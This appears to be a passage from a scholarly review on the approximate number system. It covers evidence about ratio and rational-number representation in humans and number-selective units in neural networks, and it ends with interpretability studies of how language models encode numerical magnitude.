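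The computations a system performs seem to be better evidence of what it represents than the format of its code. Clarke describes an experiment by Barth and colleagues in which five-year-olds saw two groups of blue dots disappear, one after the other, behind a block. A group of red dots then appeared, and the children could say better than chance whether there were more red dots or more blue dots in total. Comparisons alone cannot be added, so the children's states must have represented fairly definite quantities. The argument that the ANS represents rational numbers also starts from what it appears to compute.

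### Experiments with ratios

Clarke and Beck propose that the ANS represents ratios between whole numbers, and so some rational numbers that are not whole. They think this would be useful because animals have to judge probabilities from limited evidence. An animal choosing between two bushes, for instance, may care more about the proportion of ripe berries than about how many there are.

Koleen McCrink and Karen Wynn (2007) showed six-month-olds a series of displays with blue pellets and yellow Pacman shapes. The numbers varied, but there were always four pellets for every Pacman. The infants then looked longer at a display with a ratio of 2:1. When the two ratios were 3:1 and 2:1, they did not reliably notice the change. The ratios 4:1 and 2:1 differ by a factor of 2, while 3:1 and 2:1 differ by a factor of 1.5. Infants of this age can also distinguish numbers of dots that differ by a factor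 of 2, but not by a factor of 1.5. Clarke and Beck take this to suggest a shared system for ratios and numbers.

The match depends on describing the displays as ratios of one colour to the other. The pellets made up 4/5 of the items in one case and 2/3 in the other, a factor of only 1.2, which should be far too small for six-month-olds to notice. The Pacman shapes' share went from 1/5 to 1/3, a factor of about 1.7. So the result best fits ratios between the two colours, although it doesn't rule out shares of the total.

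Stephanie Denison and Fei Xu (2014) tested whether infants of 10 to 12 months could use proportions to get something they wanted. They found out whether each infant preferred pink or black lollipops. They then showed the infant two transparent jars, took one lollipop from each without revealing its colour, and put each in a separate opaque cup. For infants who preferred pink, one jar had 16 pink lollipops and 4 black ones, and the other had 24 pink and 96 black. The infants tended to crawl or walk to the cup with the lollipop from the first jar. This gave them an 80% chance of getting pink instead of 20%, even though the second jar had more pink lollipops.

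These jars alone do not rule out two simpler explanations. An infant could compare the areas of pink and black, which Denison and Xu did not control (McCrink and Wynn did), or avoid the jar with more black lollipops. Emily Szkudlarek and Brannon (2021) looked for rules like avoiding the larger number of unwanted items in children aged six to eight, who had to choose the gumball machine more likely to give them the colour they wanted. The children did better than any such rule would allow, both with pictures of gumballs and with numerals showing how many there were of each colour. But the size and spacing of the gumballs in the pictures did not vary in a way that would rule out comparing areas.

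Qu, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Rational number representation by the approximate number system*, controlled for area by adding the dumbbell illusion to the gumball task. Adults saw two boxes of red and blue dots for 1.5 seconds and chose the one with the higher ratio of a favourable colour to the other. On some trials, thin lines joined dots of one colour into pairs. On others, the same number of lines appeared but were not attached to the dots, so the amount of ink stayed the same. If people estimate ratios from the number of separate objects, joining 16 blue dots into 8 pairs should make a box with 10 red dots look less blue.

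The results of two experiments, with 26 and 24 people in the final samples, followed this prediction:

| Dots joined by lines | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| Favourable dots in the worse box | 83.1% |
| Unfavourable dots in the better box | 79.2% |
| Unfavourable dots in the worse box | 73.5% |
| Favourable dots in the better box | 67.1% |

This is good evidence that people judged ratios between numbers of things rather than areas. It applies to people who can do the task, since the researchers excluded 15 others who were not above chance when no dots were joined.

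The second experiment tested whether people worked out the ratios by deliberate reasoning. Participants repeated a line of "Mary had a little lamb" while they chose. They were right 75.3% of the time, compared with 76.6% in the first experiment, which involved no recitation. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small, recitation could have lowered accuracy by several percentage points without the researchers detecting it. Recitation also occupies mainly verbal memory, and Qu and colleagues accept that a general system for comparing ratios could have produced these results if it did not depend on words.

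### Whether ratios are rational numbers

Ball accepts the evidence about ratios but denies that it supports the representation of rational numbers. Rational numbers can be added, as in ½ + ¾ = 1¼. Ratios are more like densities, which people can compare but not add. Suppose one jar has 1 blue ball and 3 red ones, and a second has blue and red balls in a ratio of 2:3. If the second jar holds 5 balls, pouring the two together gives a ratio of 1:2. If it holds 50, the result is 7:11. The two original ratios therefore don't determine the combined ratio. The lollipop experiment didn't require infants to add.

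Qu and colleagues suggest that people may represent something closer to fractions. A ratio compares one part with another, as in 1:3, while a fraction compares a part with the whole, as in ¼. Suppose a box has 10 blue dots and 10 red ones, and blue is favourable. Joining the blue dots into pairs leaves 5 blue objects out of 15, which cuts the blue share from 1/2 to 1/3, a factor of 1.5. Joining the red dots instead raises the blue share to 2/3, a factor of 1.33. The ratio of blue to red changes by a factor of 2 in both cases. In the experiments, joining the favourable dots had the larger effect, and a model based on fractions fitted the choices better than one based on ratios.

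The analysis was exploratory, and another possible explanation is that people paid more attention to the favourable dots, which would strengthen the illusion for that colour. Qu and colleagues doubt this because people mostly chose by proportion, not by the number of favourable dots. But people's errors leaned toward the box with more favourable dots, and this bias would also increase the effect of joining those dots with lines.

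Even if people use fractions, this does not fully answer Ball. In the example with the jars, a quarter of the balls in the first jar and two fifths of those in the second are blue. These fractions add up to 13/20, but if the jars hold 4 and 5 balls, only a third of the combined balls are blue. Fractions of the same whole can be added, so if a quarter of the balls in one jar are blue and two fifths are green, 13/20 are blue or green. An experiment could ask people for the chance of getting either colour, but they might simply add the numbers of blue and green balls before comparing them with the total. To test whether people add fractions, researchers would have to show them the two fractions separately, with different totals.

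Peacocke makes the related demand that a system that represents rational numbers should place them on a single number line, so that it can treat three and a half as more than three and less than four. The ratio experiments do not test this. *Part–whole effects in visual number estimation* comes closer, because it raises the possibility that people sometimes register nine half-objects as 4.5, which would lie between the values for four and five whole objects. But half-objects also have less area, and people tend to give lower estimates when objects are smaller, so the effect is evidence for this possibility only if it is larger than size alone would produce.

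Clarke and Beck's reply to an earlier objection by Marshall suggests how they could answer both critics. Marshall had argued that the ANS cannot represent rational numbers because it is not sensitive to the fact that there is always another rational number between any two. Clarke and Beck answer that a system can represent 2.5 without being able to represent 2.7452294861, just as it can represent 7 but not a trillion. Requiring more would mean relying on the strong sensitivity principle, which they reject. They could say the same about addition. The ANS is sensitive to ratios, which they regard as essential to the rational numbers.

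This answer shows that the ANS might represent rational numbers even though nobody has found it adding them. But it gives little reason to prefer that description to Ball's, because a system that represented only ratios would also be sensitive to ratios. It is also unclear which number the system would represent. For a jar with one blue ball and three red ones, the ratio of blue to red corresponds to 1/3, and the fraction of balls that are blue corresponds to 1/4. Clarke and Beck acknowledge that the infant experiments do not settle which of these infants use, so for now it is safer to claim that the ANS represents ratios.

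### A separate system for ratios

Clarke and Beck think that the ANS first estimates whole numbers and then works out ratios between them. Hubbard and Matthews (2021), in *Ratio-based perceptual foundations for rational numbers, and perhaps whole numbers, too?*, suggest instead that the perception of ratios may come first, and that whole numbers may be the special case in which the denominator is 1.

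The best evidence for a general ratio system is that people can compare ratios across different kinds of quantity. Matthews and Dana Chesney (2015) had college students compare fractions such as 4/7 with the ratios shown by pairs of dot arrays, and compare the ratios shown by pairs of dot arrays with those shown by pairs of circles of different areas. The students answered too quickly to count, and their errors followed Weber's law. In a 2020 study by Park and colleagues, people's skill with ratios of line lengths was more closely related to their skill with ratios in other formats than to how well they could tell which of two lines was longer. The evidence against a general system is that children become able to reason about proportions at different ages for discrete and continuous quantities, and use different strategies for them.

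Clarke and Beck reply that the ratio system could be part of the ANS even if it is a separate mechanism. Psychologists regard the visual system as one system because of its function, although its many parts work fairly independently. Clarke and Beck likewise define the ANS by its function, as whatever represents numbers in accordance with Weber's law. This reply avoids the objection partly by definition, and it becomes awkward if the same mechanism also compares lines and circles, since its function would then not be specific to number.

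Qu and colleagues have a stronger reply, at least for the gumball task. Joining dots with lines changes people's judgments of ratio, as it changes their judgments of number. A ratio system that bypassed the ANS would need its own way of picking out separate objects. Some mechanisms that register number do not pick out separate objects, since Michele Fornaciai and Joonkoo Park found that joining the dots does not affect early responses to number in the visual cortex. So the ratio judgments probably use estimates from the ANS, even if a more general system then compares them.

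### Evidence for an irrational number

No experiment that only asks people to tell quantities apart could show that the ANS represents √2 rather than a nearby rational number. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, an observer should distinguish √2 from 7/5 only about 51% of the time. Enough trials might reveal even that difference, but there are always rational numbers closer to √2, such as 17/12 and then 99/70. Nor could such an experiment show that the ANS represents 2.5 rather than an irrational number, because there are irrational numbers arbitrarily close to 2.5. To this extent, Dramkin and Odic are right about the limits of behavioural evidence.

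Clarke and Beck stop at the rational numbers partly because of how the ANS would compute its values. If it gets values other than whole numbers by comparing whole numbers, it can never reach an irrational one, since no ratio of whole numbers is irrational. To refute them, researchers would have to find the ANS performing a different kind of computation, and Clarke and Beck suggest looking at square roots and logarithms. A logarithmic vehicle would not be enough, because the system would have to represent the logarithm itself and use it in later steps. Researchers would also have to rule out that the system uses a rational approximation, such as 1.4 for √2.

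Clarke and Beck also warn that some apparent examples might not involve numbers. Someone who can judge the area of a circle from its radius need not represent π, because vision may represent lengths and areas without assigning them numbers in any unit.

A general ratio system like the one Hubbard and Matthews describe would make irrational contents more plausible, because it would also handle ratios between lengths, such as the √2 ratio of a square's diagonal to its side. If people could use the same system to match that ratio to a ratio between collections of dots, Clarke and Beck's explanation of why the ANS represents only rational numbers would no longer cover everything the system does. It would still be hard to show that the system represented the ratio as exactly √2, since the closest match using a collection of 12 dots would be 17 dots to 12.

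## Number-tuned units in networks trained on images

Some artificial neural networks are shown pictures of dots, as infants and adults are in the ANS experiments, and some of their units respond to the number of dots much as neurons in monkeys do. The dispute about number, area and density applies almost unchanged to these units. The researchers who found them mostly wanted to explain where the number sense comes from and seldom asked what the units represent, so conclusions about what they represent usually go beyond the researchers' papers.

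### A network that learned to reproduce pictures

Stoianov and Zorzi (2012), in *Emergence of a ‘visual number sense’ in hierarchical generative models*, trained a network on 51,200 black-and-white pictures, each with up to 32 objects of varying size. The network learned to reconstruct each picture from the activations in its two hidden layers. Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, stress that this kind of training involves no task, labels or reward; the network only builds a model of its input.

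Stoianov and Zorzi then used regression to predict the activation of each unit in the second hidden layer from the logarithms of the number of objects and their total area. They counted a unit as a number detector if its activation depended strongly on number and hardly at all on area. The activity of these detectors changed steadily with the logarithm of number rather than peaking at a preferred number. The cells that Roitman, Brannon and Platt recorded in monkeys behaved similarly.

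Stoianov and Zorzi added a readout to the network and trained it to classify whether a picture had more objects than a reference number, either 8 or 16. It classified 93% of new pictures correctly. Its errors followed Weber's law, with a Weber fraction of 0.15, close to the human average. The fraction stayed between 0.13 and 0.17 when they fixed the objects' size or total area, or varied their shape or density.

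Most units in the network's first hidden layer responded to local contrast, and a few responded to total area. The number detectors combined the local signals, and inhibition from the area units corrected their response for the size of the objects, so the network does not seem to pick out objects one by one. This is an indirect model of the kind that Clarke and Beck compare to depth perception, because area enters the calculation but has little effect on the result.

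However, the training pictures showed only objects in varying numbers, so number was one of the few ways they differed. Stoianov and Zorzi asked whether training on natural images would have the same effect.

### Tuned units in a network that recognises objects

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every part of a picture. They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories such as "box turtle" and "tennis ball". After training, it categorised half of new photographs correctly. The researchers then removed the layers that assign the category and showed the rest of the network 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots.

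The pictures came in three sets, each with seven pictures of every number. In the first set, all dots were about the same size. The second kept the total area of the dots and the average distance between them constant. The third varied the shapes of the items and, for numbers above four, gave every collection the same convex hull. A unit counted as number-selective if an analysis of variance found an effect of number, but no effect of set and no interaction between the two. In the last layer, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) met this criterion.

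Like the monkey neurons, each of these units responded most to one number and less to neighbouring numbers, and its tuning curve was symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Two other compressed scales fitted the curves about as well, so the result is stronger evidence for a compressed scale than for a logarithmic one in particular.

### Tuning without training

Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that number-selective units can arise without training. *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), their university's account in KAIST Breakthroughs, describes such units in a network with random weights. The units followed Weber's law, and a readout could use them to compare numbers even when total area or dot size pointed to the wrong answer.

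In an earlier abstract, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, the same group (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) made such a network by taking AlexNet, an image network already trained to recognise objects, and shuffling the weights within each layer. Shuffling destroys what the filters had learned but keeps the same collection of weights, so some trace of training might remain. Any such trace does not seem to matter much, because other researchers have since found units that pass the same test in networks with randomly drawn weights.

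The two groups explain the tuning differently. Kim's group traces it to units in earlier layers whose activity rises or falls steadily with number. A later unit that sums input from both kinds can respond most strongly to a number in between. Nasr and colleagues found few of these steadily rising or falling units in their network, and removing them left the tuning much the same. But they counted only units that also passed the test for number-selectivity. A unit whose activity rose with both number and area would have failed that test, but could still have contributed to tuning in a later layer.

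### How many pictures the test needs

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the claim about trained networks was a statistical error. They repeated Nasr and colleagues' analysis with more pictures of each number in each set. The share of selective units fell from 9.6% to about 2% with twenty pictures, and to zero with eighty. With only seven pictures, even in a network with random weights, 12.8% of units counted as "selective."

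These figures support a narrower conclusion than theirs. If no unit responded to number, about 1% of units would still pass the test for an effect of number by chance. That is 376 units, far fewer than 3,601. Using more pictures also makes a real effect of number easier to detect. Most of the units must therefore have dropped out because the larger sample revealed that the stimulus set affected them too. They probably respond to both number and something that differs between the sets, such as dot size or spacing.

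Zhang and Wu do not compare this with human vision, but people would probably fail the same test in a large enough experiment, because dot size and convex hull bias their estimates too. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, gave people and generative networks the same comparison task. An earlier version, *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019), reports that continuous features significantly affected the responses of both. The share of units that pass a significance test depends on how many pictures the researchers use, so the share of each unit's variation that comes from number would be more informative.

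Zhang and Wu's other experiment gives stronger reason to doubt that these units represent number. They trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots. It was right 95.6% of the time on new pictures like those in training, and about 60% of its units passed the strict test even with a hundred pictures per condition. When the size of the objects varied by 50% more than in training, accuracy fell to 64.2% and no units passed. Accuracy stayed high only for the numbers 1, 2 and 4. A control for size can therefore work within the range of sizes a network was trained on but fail just outside it.

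### Number and proportion

The most thorough recent study comes partly from the group that first reported tuning without training, since Jaeson Jang worked on both. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, compared untrained networks with networks that had learned from photographs. In AlexNet the two looked alike on the usual measures, but not on a harder task with arrays of black and white dots. A readout had to choose the array with the higher proportion of white dots when that array contained fewer white dots:

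| AlexNet | Untrained | Trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Number-selective units | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Correct on which array has more dots | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Correct on proportion when the count of white dots conflicts | 49.9% | 60.6% |

Cho and colleagues explain the difference by the geometry of the activations. They identified the directions along which activations vary with number and the directions along which activations vary with proportion. In all twelve kinds of network, training increased the angle between the two sets of directions. Training also reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations of number and proportion. Both changes appeared in each of three sets of pictures that controlled for dot size, total area or extent.

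Training without category labels had the same effect, as did training on computer-generated patterns. Training with randomly shuffled labels made the separation worse than in an untrained network. So ordinary visual learning adds little to the network's ability to tell more dots from fewer, but it does help to separate number from proportion, although a score of 60.6% is still modest. Both quantities depend on how many dots there are, so the result does not show that number is equally separate from area.

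### Joining the dots

The dumbbell experiments, in which joining dots with lines lowers people's estimates, suggest a test for networks. Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018) hold in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity* that number depends on connected components, not on the size, shape or arrangement of the parts. If a unit that prefers eight separate dots responds to the number of connected things, it should prefer sixteen dots when they are joined into eight pairs. If it responds to ink or to round shapes, the number of dots it prefers should hardly change, or should fall.

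In *Perceptual rather than physical numerosity is encoded*, Yu, Su and colleagues compared the numbers that units preferred for separate and joined dots in two networks trained on photographs, AlexNet and the deeper VGG16. In VGG16, the preferred numbers differed significantly between the two kinds of dots. The deviation in its last convolutional layer also differed significantly from the deviation in eight people whose brains they scanned. They concluded that brains and trained networks encode the number people perceive.

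This is the closest anyone has come to the human experiment, but it measures tuning, not estimates. The direct test would be to train a readout on separate dots and then test it on joined ones. None of the network studies described here did this, or looked for the effect in an untrained network. Illusory lines would make the test stricter, because there is no drawn line between the dots for a filter to detect. *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS* cites studies in which task-irrelevant illusory connections also made people underestimate number.

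### Who makes the decision

Nasr and colleagues fed the activations of their number-selective units into a small second network, which they trained to detect whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time on new pictures. When it was wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number was 9% lower than when it was right. Number-selective neurons in monkeys also respond less to their preferred number when the animal makes a mistake.

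In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) found units that respond most to a picture with no dots and progressively less as dots are added. Removing these units specifically impaired judgments of zero. Cho and colleagues removed the directions for number and measured how much worse a readout of proportion became, then removed the directions for proportion and tested a readout of number. The readouts worsened less when the angle between the two sets of directions was larger, which suggests that the geometry affects how well the activations can be read.

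But the researchers had trained the readouts. On its own, an object-recognition network outputs only categories such as "tennis ball", not the number of dots. These interventions show that number-selective units can support a decision about number once researchers have trained a readout to make it. To test whether the network itself uses these units, researchers could remove them and check whether this impairs object naming more than removing the same number of other units. None of these studies reports that experiment.

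### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text, can answer "how many?" directly. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, dating from 2021 to 2025, on 10,800 pictures of 1 to 100 objects. The models chose from twelve numbers and were right between 16% and 84% of the time. The strongest current systems may well do better.

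The better models did not depend on total area. Four of them averaged 78% when area rose with number and 79% when it stayed constant. The three weaker models improved from 20% to 32% when area stayed constant, perhaps because they used smaller object size as a cue to larger number.

Even a score of 84% does not show that a model counts, because the options above four (5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100) were far enough apart for estimation to work well. An observer who made no mistakes up to four and estimated the rest with a Weber fraction of 0.15, choosing the nearest option on a logarithmic scale, would score about 88%. The models' tendency to underestimate large collections should also be interpreted cautiously, since 100 was the highest option and any mistake about 100 objects had to be too low.

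Fu and colleagues trained probes that could decode number from early layers of the vision component, even in models that answered badly. They attribute most of the difference in performance to the language component, which turns this information into words. For example, two versions of the model InternVL3 have the same type of vision component but language components of very different sizes, and they scored 16% and 77%. However, the probes were trained on dots of a fixed size, so total area increased with number and the probes may have detected area instead. The models' answers cannot depend on area alone, though. The benchmark also has no pictures with joined objects.

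### The untrained network as a test case

An untrained network carries information about number, because a readout can recover it. But nothing shaped the network to do so. Its weights are random, nobody rewarded it for responding to number, and it has no ancestors that survived because they could tell eight from sixteen. With tens of thousands of units that each combine many earlier ones at random, some will happen to respond most strongly to four dots and others to ten. The researchers then pick out these units. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes units in an untrained network that respond selectively to faces, so such selectivity is not unique to number.

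Many philosophers think that a state has content only if it has a function, something that evolution, learning or a designer selected it to do. On this view, the untrained unit that peaks at four represents nothing. It makes no mistake if it responds strongly to five dots, because it wasn't supposed to respond to anything. Once someone trains a readout to compare numbers, the units and the readout together have a function and can perform it badly, but that function comes from the experimenter.

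The trained networks differ in how clearly they meet the same requirement. Zhang and Wu trained their network to name numbers, so when it misjudged larger objects it got the number wrong. Stoianov and Zorzi's detectors also have a plausible function, because information about how many objects a picture contains should help a network to reproduce it. Nasr and colleagues' units are more doubtful, because their network was trained to recognise objects. Its response to number may be a by-product, as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood. Cho and colleagues found that such units are slightly more common before training than after it, which also suggests a by-product.

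If carrying information is enough for content, without a function, the untrained units do represent something, but it is harder to say what. They carry information about number mixed with information about size or spacing, and the information alone doesn't settle whether number is the content and the rest is a bias. For people, Clarke and Beck could point to judgments that follow number across dots and tones, but these networks take only pictures. It is also hard to say when such a unit would be wrong, because a unit that responds most to four dots and somewhat less to five carries information about both.

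The choice also affects what we should say about newborns. Kim's group suggests that the innate number sense could arise from random wiring before any experience. If so, a newborn's neurons and the units of an untrained network might have the same tuning for the same reason. If content requires a function, they could still differ in content, because evolution may have preserved the newborn's wiring because it helps in judging number. If information is enough for content, the same tuning to the same displays would give them the same content.

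## Magnitude-like directions in language models: what has been measured

A language model receives text, so the number twenty usually appears in its input as the numeral "20" rather than as twenty objects. Its activations still vary with the size of the number. Some researchers compare this result to the human mental number line, while others who studied the same or closely related models describe codes with quite different shapes. This research requires access to a model's activations, so the results come from open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

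### From numerals to directions

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B splits numbers into single digits. Each token starts as an activation vector called its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. The model's layers then change the vector based on the earlier tokens, so the vector for "20" in the tenth layer can depend on the text before it.

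To look for a magnitude direction, researchers feed in sentences that differ only in the numeral, such as "The number 20 is a quantity", and record the activations at the numeral in some layer. They may then fit a probe for the number or its logarithm, and test it on numbers it has not seen. Or they may measure how far apart the vectors for each pair of numbers are, and compare these distances with the ones that a candidate code would produce:

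| Pair | Logarithmic code | Linear code | Digits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.69 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 and 200 | 0.69 | 100 | 1 |
| 19 and 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |

The three doublings can distinguish a logarithmic code from a linear one, but not from a code that stores numbers as strings of digits, because the two numbers in each pair differ in only one digit. Distinguishing a logarithmic code from a digit code requires a pair like 19 and 20, which are close together on both magnitude scales but have no digit in common.

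### Logarithmic spacing and linear probes

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for a number line without using labels that matched vectors to numbers. They gave six models prompts that repeated several numbers and left the last one for the model to complete. They then extracted the direction along which the activations at the final equals sign differed most. The numbers came in groups around powers of ten, and the researchers measured the spacing of the groups with an index that is 1 if the powers of ten are equally spaced, as on a logarithmic scale, and 10 if the spacing is linear. The six models scored between 0.54 and 1.33, with Mistral at 1.05. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 1.14 means little because the numbers were so poorly ordered along the direction.

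A direction that encoded only the length of the numerals would also score about 1, because the average numeral gets about one digit longer from one group to the next. AlQuabeh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random strings of letters. The main direction accounted for 31% to 60% of the variation among numbers but only 16% to 24% of the variation among letter strings, so length is probably not the whole explanation. It may still be part of it, because in Mistral the letter strings also fell more or less in order along a compressed line.

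The results of Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) are compatible with a logarithmic code, despite the paper's title, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They trained probes on addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, using two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. To keep the regression stable over such a wide range, they had the probes predict the logarithm of each number. They found that a weighted sum of activations gives roughly log *n*, so "linear" describes how the probe reads the state, not how the numbers are spaced. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half of the numbers came out within 1% of the right answer, and a more complex probe did no better.

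*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reconciles the two papers differently, by pointing out that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range. A straight line through the curve at 90 and 110 would decode the state for 100 as 100.5. But a line through the curve at 1 and 1,000 would decode it as about 667, and Zhu and colleagues' numbers covered a far wider range than 1 to 1,000. Zhu and colleagues' choice of target therefore explains their result better than the near-straightness of the curve does.

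A state can also support both a logarithmic and a linear read-out at once. Suppose that one coordinate of a vector is log *n* and another is *n*/1,000. Between 1 and 1,000, the first changes by 6.9 and the second by 1, so the distances between vectors look mostly logarithmic. Yet a probe that reads only the second coordinate recovers *n* exactly. Something similar may explain another result from AlQuabeh and colleagues. When they used a method that finds the direction that best predicts the number, the spacing became less compressed in every model, and Mistral's index rose from about 1 to about 15, with a wide margin of error. They think this method distorts the true spacing. It could equally have found a different direction that already existed in the model, in which case a model can have more than one magnitude direction.

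### Digits and waves

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) begins with the errors that models make. A noisy magnitude code should produce wrong answers close to the right one. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had misread one digit. The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit. By Weber's law, 121 and 122 should be much harder to compare than 121 and 821, but the model was wrong on 6% of the pairs that differed in the units digit and 8% of those that differed in the hundreds digit.

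Levy and Geva then trained probes that place each digit on a circle with ten positions. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. With the numbers written in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%, and a probe that placed the whole number on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time. On a circle 9 is next to 0, so 19 and 20 differ by only one step on each of two circles. But 19 and 29 differ by one step on just one circle, so if the circles are the same size, 19 is still closer to 29 than to 20.

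To test whether the model uses this circular code, Levy and Geva rotated its representation of one digit halfway round the circle while Llama 3 8B completed sums such as "375 + 0 =". Rotating the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. An intervention along a linear direction produced a chosen number less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva accept that the models may also encode number in other ways.

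Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 with a probe that treats each embedding as a mixture of waves. A number's position on a wave that repeats every ten numbers gives its last digit, and its position on a wave that repeats every two shows whether it is even. Its positions on waves that take hundreds of numbers to repeat show roughly how large it is. Together, these positions can identify the number exactly. In most of the models this probe was nearly perfect, and it did better than probes for the number or its logarithm. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings showed little sign of waves. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can add accurately without them.

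*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), from much the same group, extended the result to later layers and ordinary sentences. Number embeddings in models from three families had the same 63 strongest frequencies, but embeddings of other word pieces did not agree in this way. The researchers also pushed activations toward the wave pattern for the right answer on problems that models had answered wrongly. This corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and 42% of those in division, depending on the model and layer.

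These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. The circle for the units digit is itself a wave that repeats every ten numbers. A vector with thousands of dimensions can hold waves, digits and a logarithm at once, and different methods will pick out different parts. Distances between vectors mostly reflect the components that vary most, but a probe can find a component that barely affects those distances. The studies also examined different stages of the model, with Kadlčík and colleagues studying input embeddings and AlQuabeh and colleagues studying states in later layers.

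However, a visible wave is not always usable. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in every type of model they examined, and even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an older type of network called an LSTM on the same data. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger wave of period 10, but a linear probe could read the last digit better than chance only from the transformer's embeddings. Other variation among the LSTM's embeddings obscured the wave.

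### Distances among 26 numbers

Cacioli's study borrows the most from research on the number sense. It was a preregistered test of instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and Cacioli later added Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model processed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, each in five sentences. At each layer, Cacioli averaged the five vectors for each number and measured the distance between the averages for all 325 pairs of numbers.

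Cacioli then compared these distances with the ones that logarithmic and linear scales predict. In the upper half of Llama's layers, the rank correlation with the logarithmic distances was between 0.93 and 0.96 at its best, against 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear ones. The logarithmic scale also fit better in every upper layer of Mistral and Qwen, though less clearly in Qwen. Cacioli also tested a scale based on a power of the number, *n* to the power β, where β = 1 is linear and values near 0 are almost logarithmic. The best-fitting β was about 0.01 in all three language models.

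Several controls address other explanations:

- **Number of digits.** Longer numerals might simply have different vectors from shorter ones. They do, but the logarithm of the number accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances on its own, and the number of digits for 8% to 15%.
- **Frequency.** Small numbers are more common in text, so the models might have arranged the numerals by how common they are. Cacioli matched the numbers with 26 nouns that the model found about equally likely. The nouns showed no such line. Their distances followed their meanings much more closely than their frequencies.
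- **Tokens and sentences.** Splitting numerals into several tokens made almost no difference to the fit. When Cacioli shuffled the numbers among the sentences, the distances followed the numerals and not the words around them.

These controls make it hard to explain the result by length or frequency alone. They are less informative about the digit and wave codes because of the numbers Cacioli chose. Sixteen of the 26 are multiples of ten, which all fall at the same point on any wave that repeats every two, five or ten numbers. The set also has no pair like 19 and 20, which are close in value but share no digits. Cacioli planned to test for leftover waves only if the smooth scales fitted badly, and they fitted well, so the test was not run. The distances establish that these models' states contain a strongly compressed magnitude component, but they don't establish that the digit code is minor,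 because it would be hard to detect with these numbers.

### Weber fractions from multiple-choice answers

Cacioli also asked the models to compare quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and estimated a Weber fraction from their answers:

| Model | Correct answers | Weber fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Mistral | 74.8% | 0.53 | not given |
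| Qwen | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 |

Llama's and Qwen's Weber fractions are within the range that Cacioli gives for people, 0.10 to 0.25. But Llama's interval is so wide that the model could be much more or much less precise than people, and Qwen's interval rules out very little. In Mistral, the absolute difference between the quantities predicted the answers better than the ratio did, so a Weber fraction does not describe its behaviour well.

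A Weber fraction does not describe Llama's performance very well either. By the formula for *d*, an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 should be right about 57% of the time when one quantity is 1.05 times the other, and almost always when it is three times the other. Llama was right 75% of the time at the smaller ratio, which is better than the formula predicts, and 89% of the time at the larger one, which is much worse. Some of its errors must therefore come from something other than noise on a magnitude scale, such as misunderstanding an expression. When Llama compared ordinary numerals, it was right 99.9% of the time, so its accuracy could hardly vary with ratio.

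Mistral's results with numerals are inconsistent. In one part of the paper it scores 50.0% because it always prefers the same answer position, and Cacioli concludes that it cannot use its magnitude code to produce answers. But in an intervention that also used numerals, the two models score 97.6% and 99.4%. The wording of the prompt may explain the 50.0% score. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) report in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* that the models they tested, including an earlier Mistral 7B, compared numerals in the same notation perfectly.

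Cacioli ran the same experiments with durations and distances, and found logarithmic geometry for 19 durations from one second to one year and for 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. But Llama and Mistral were right only 47% to 50% of the time when asked which of two durations or distances was greater. Cacioli takes this to show that a model can have the geometry without being able to use it.

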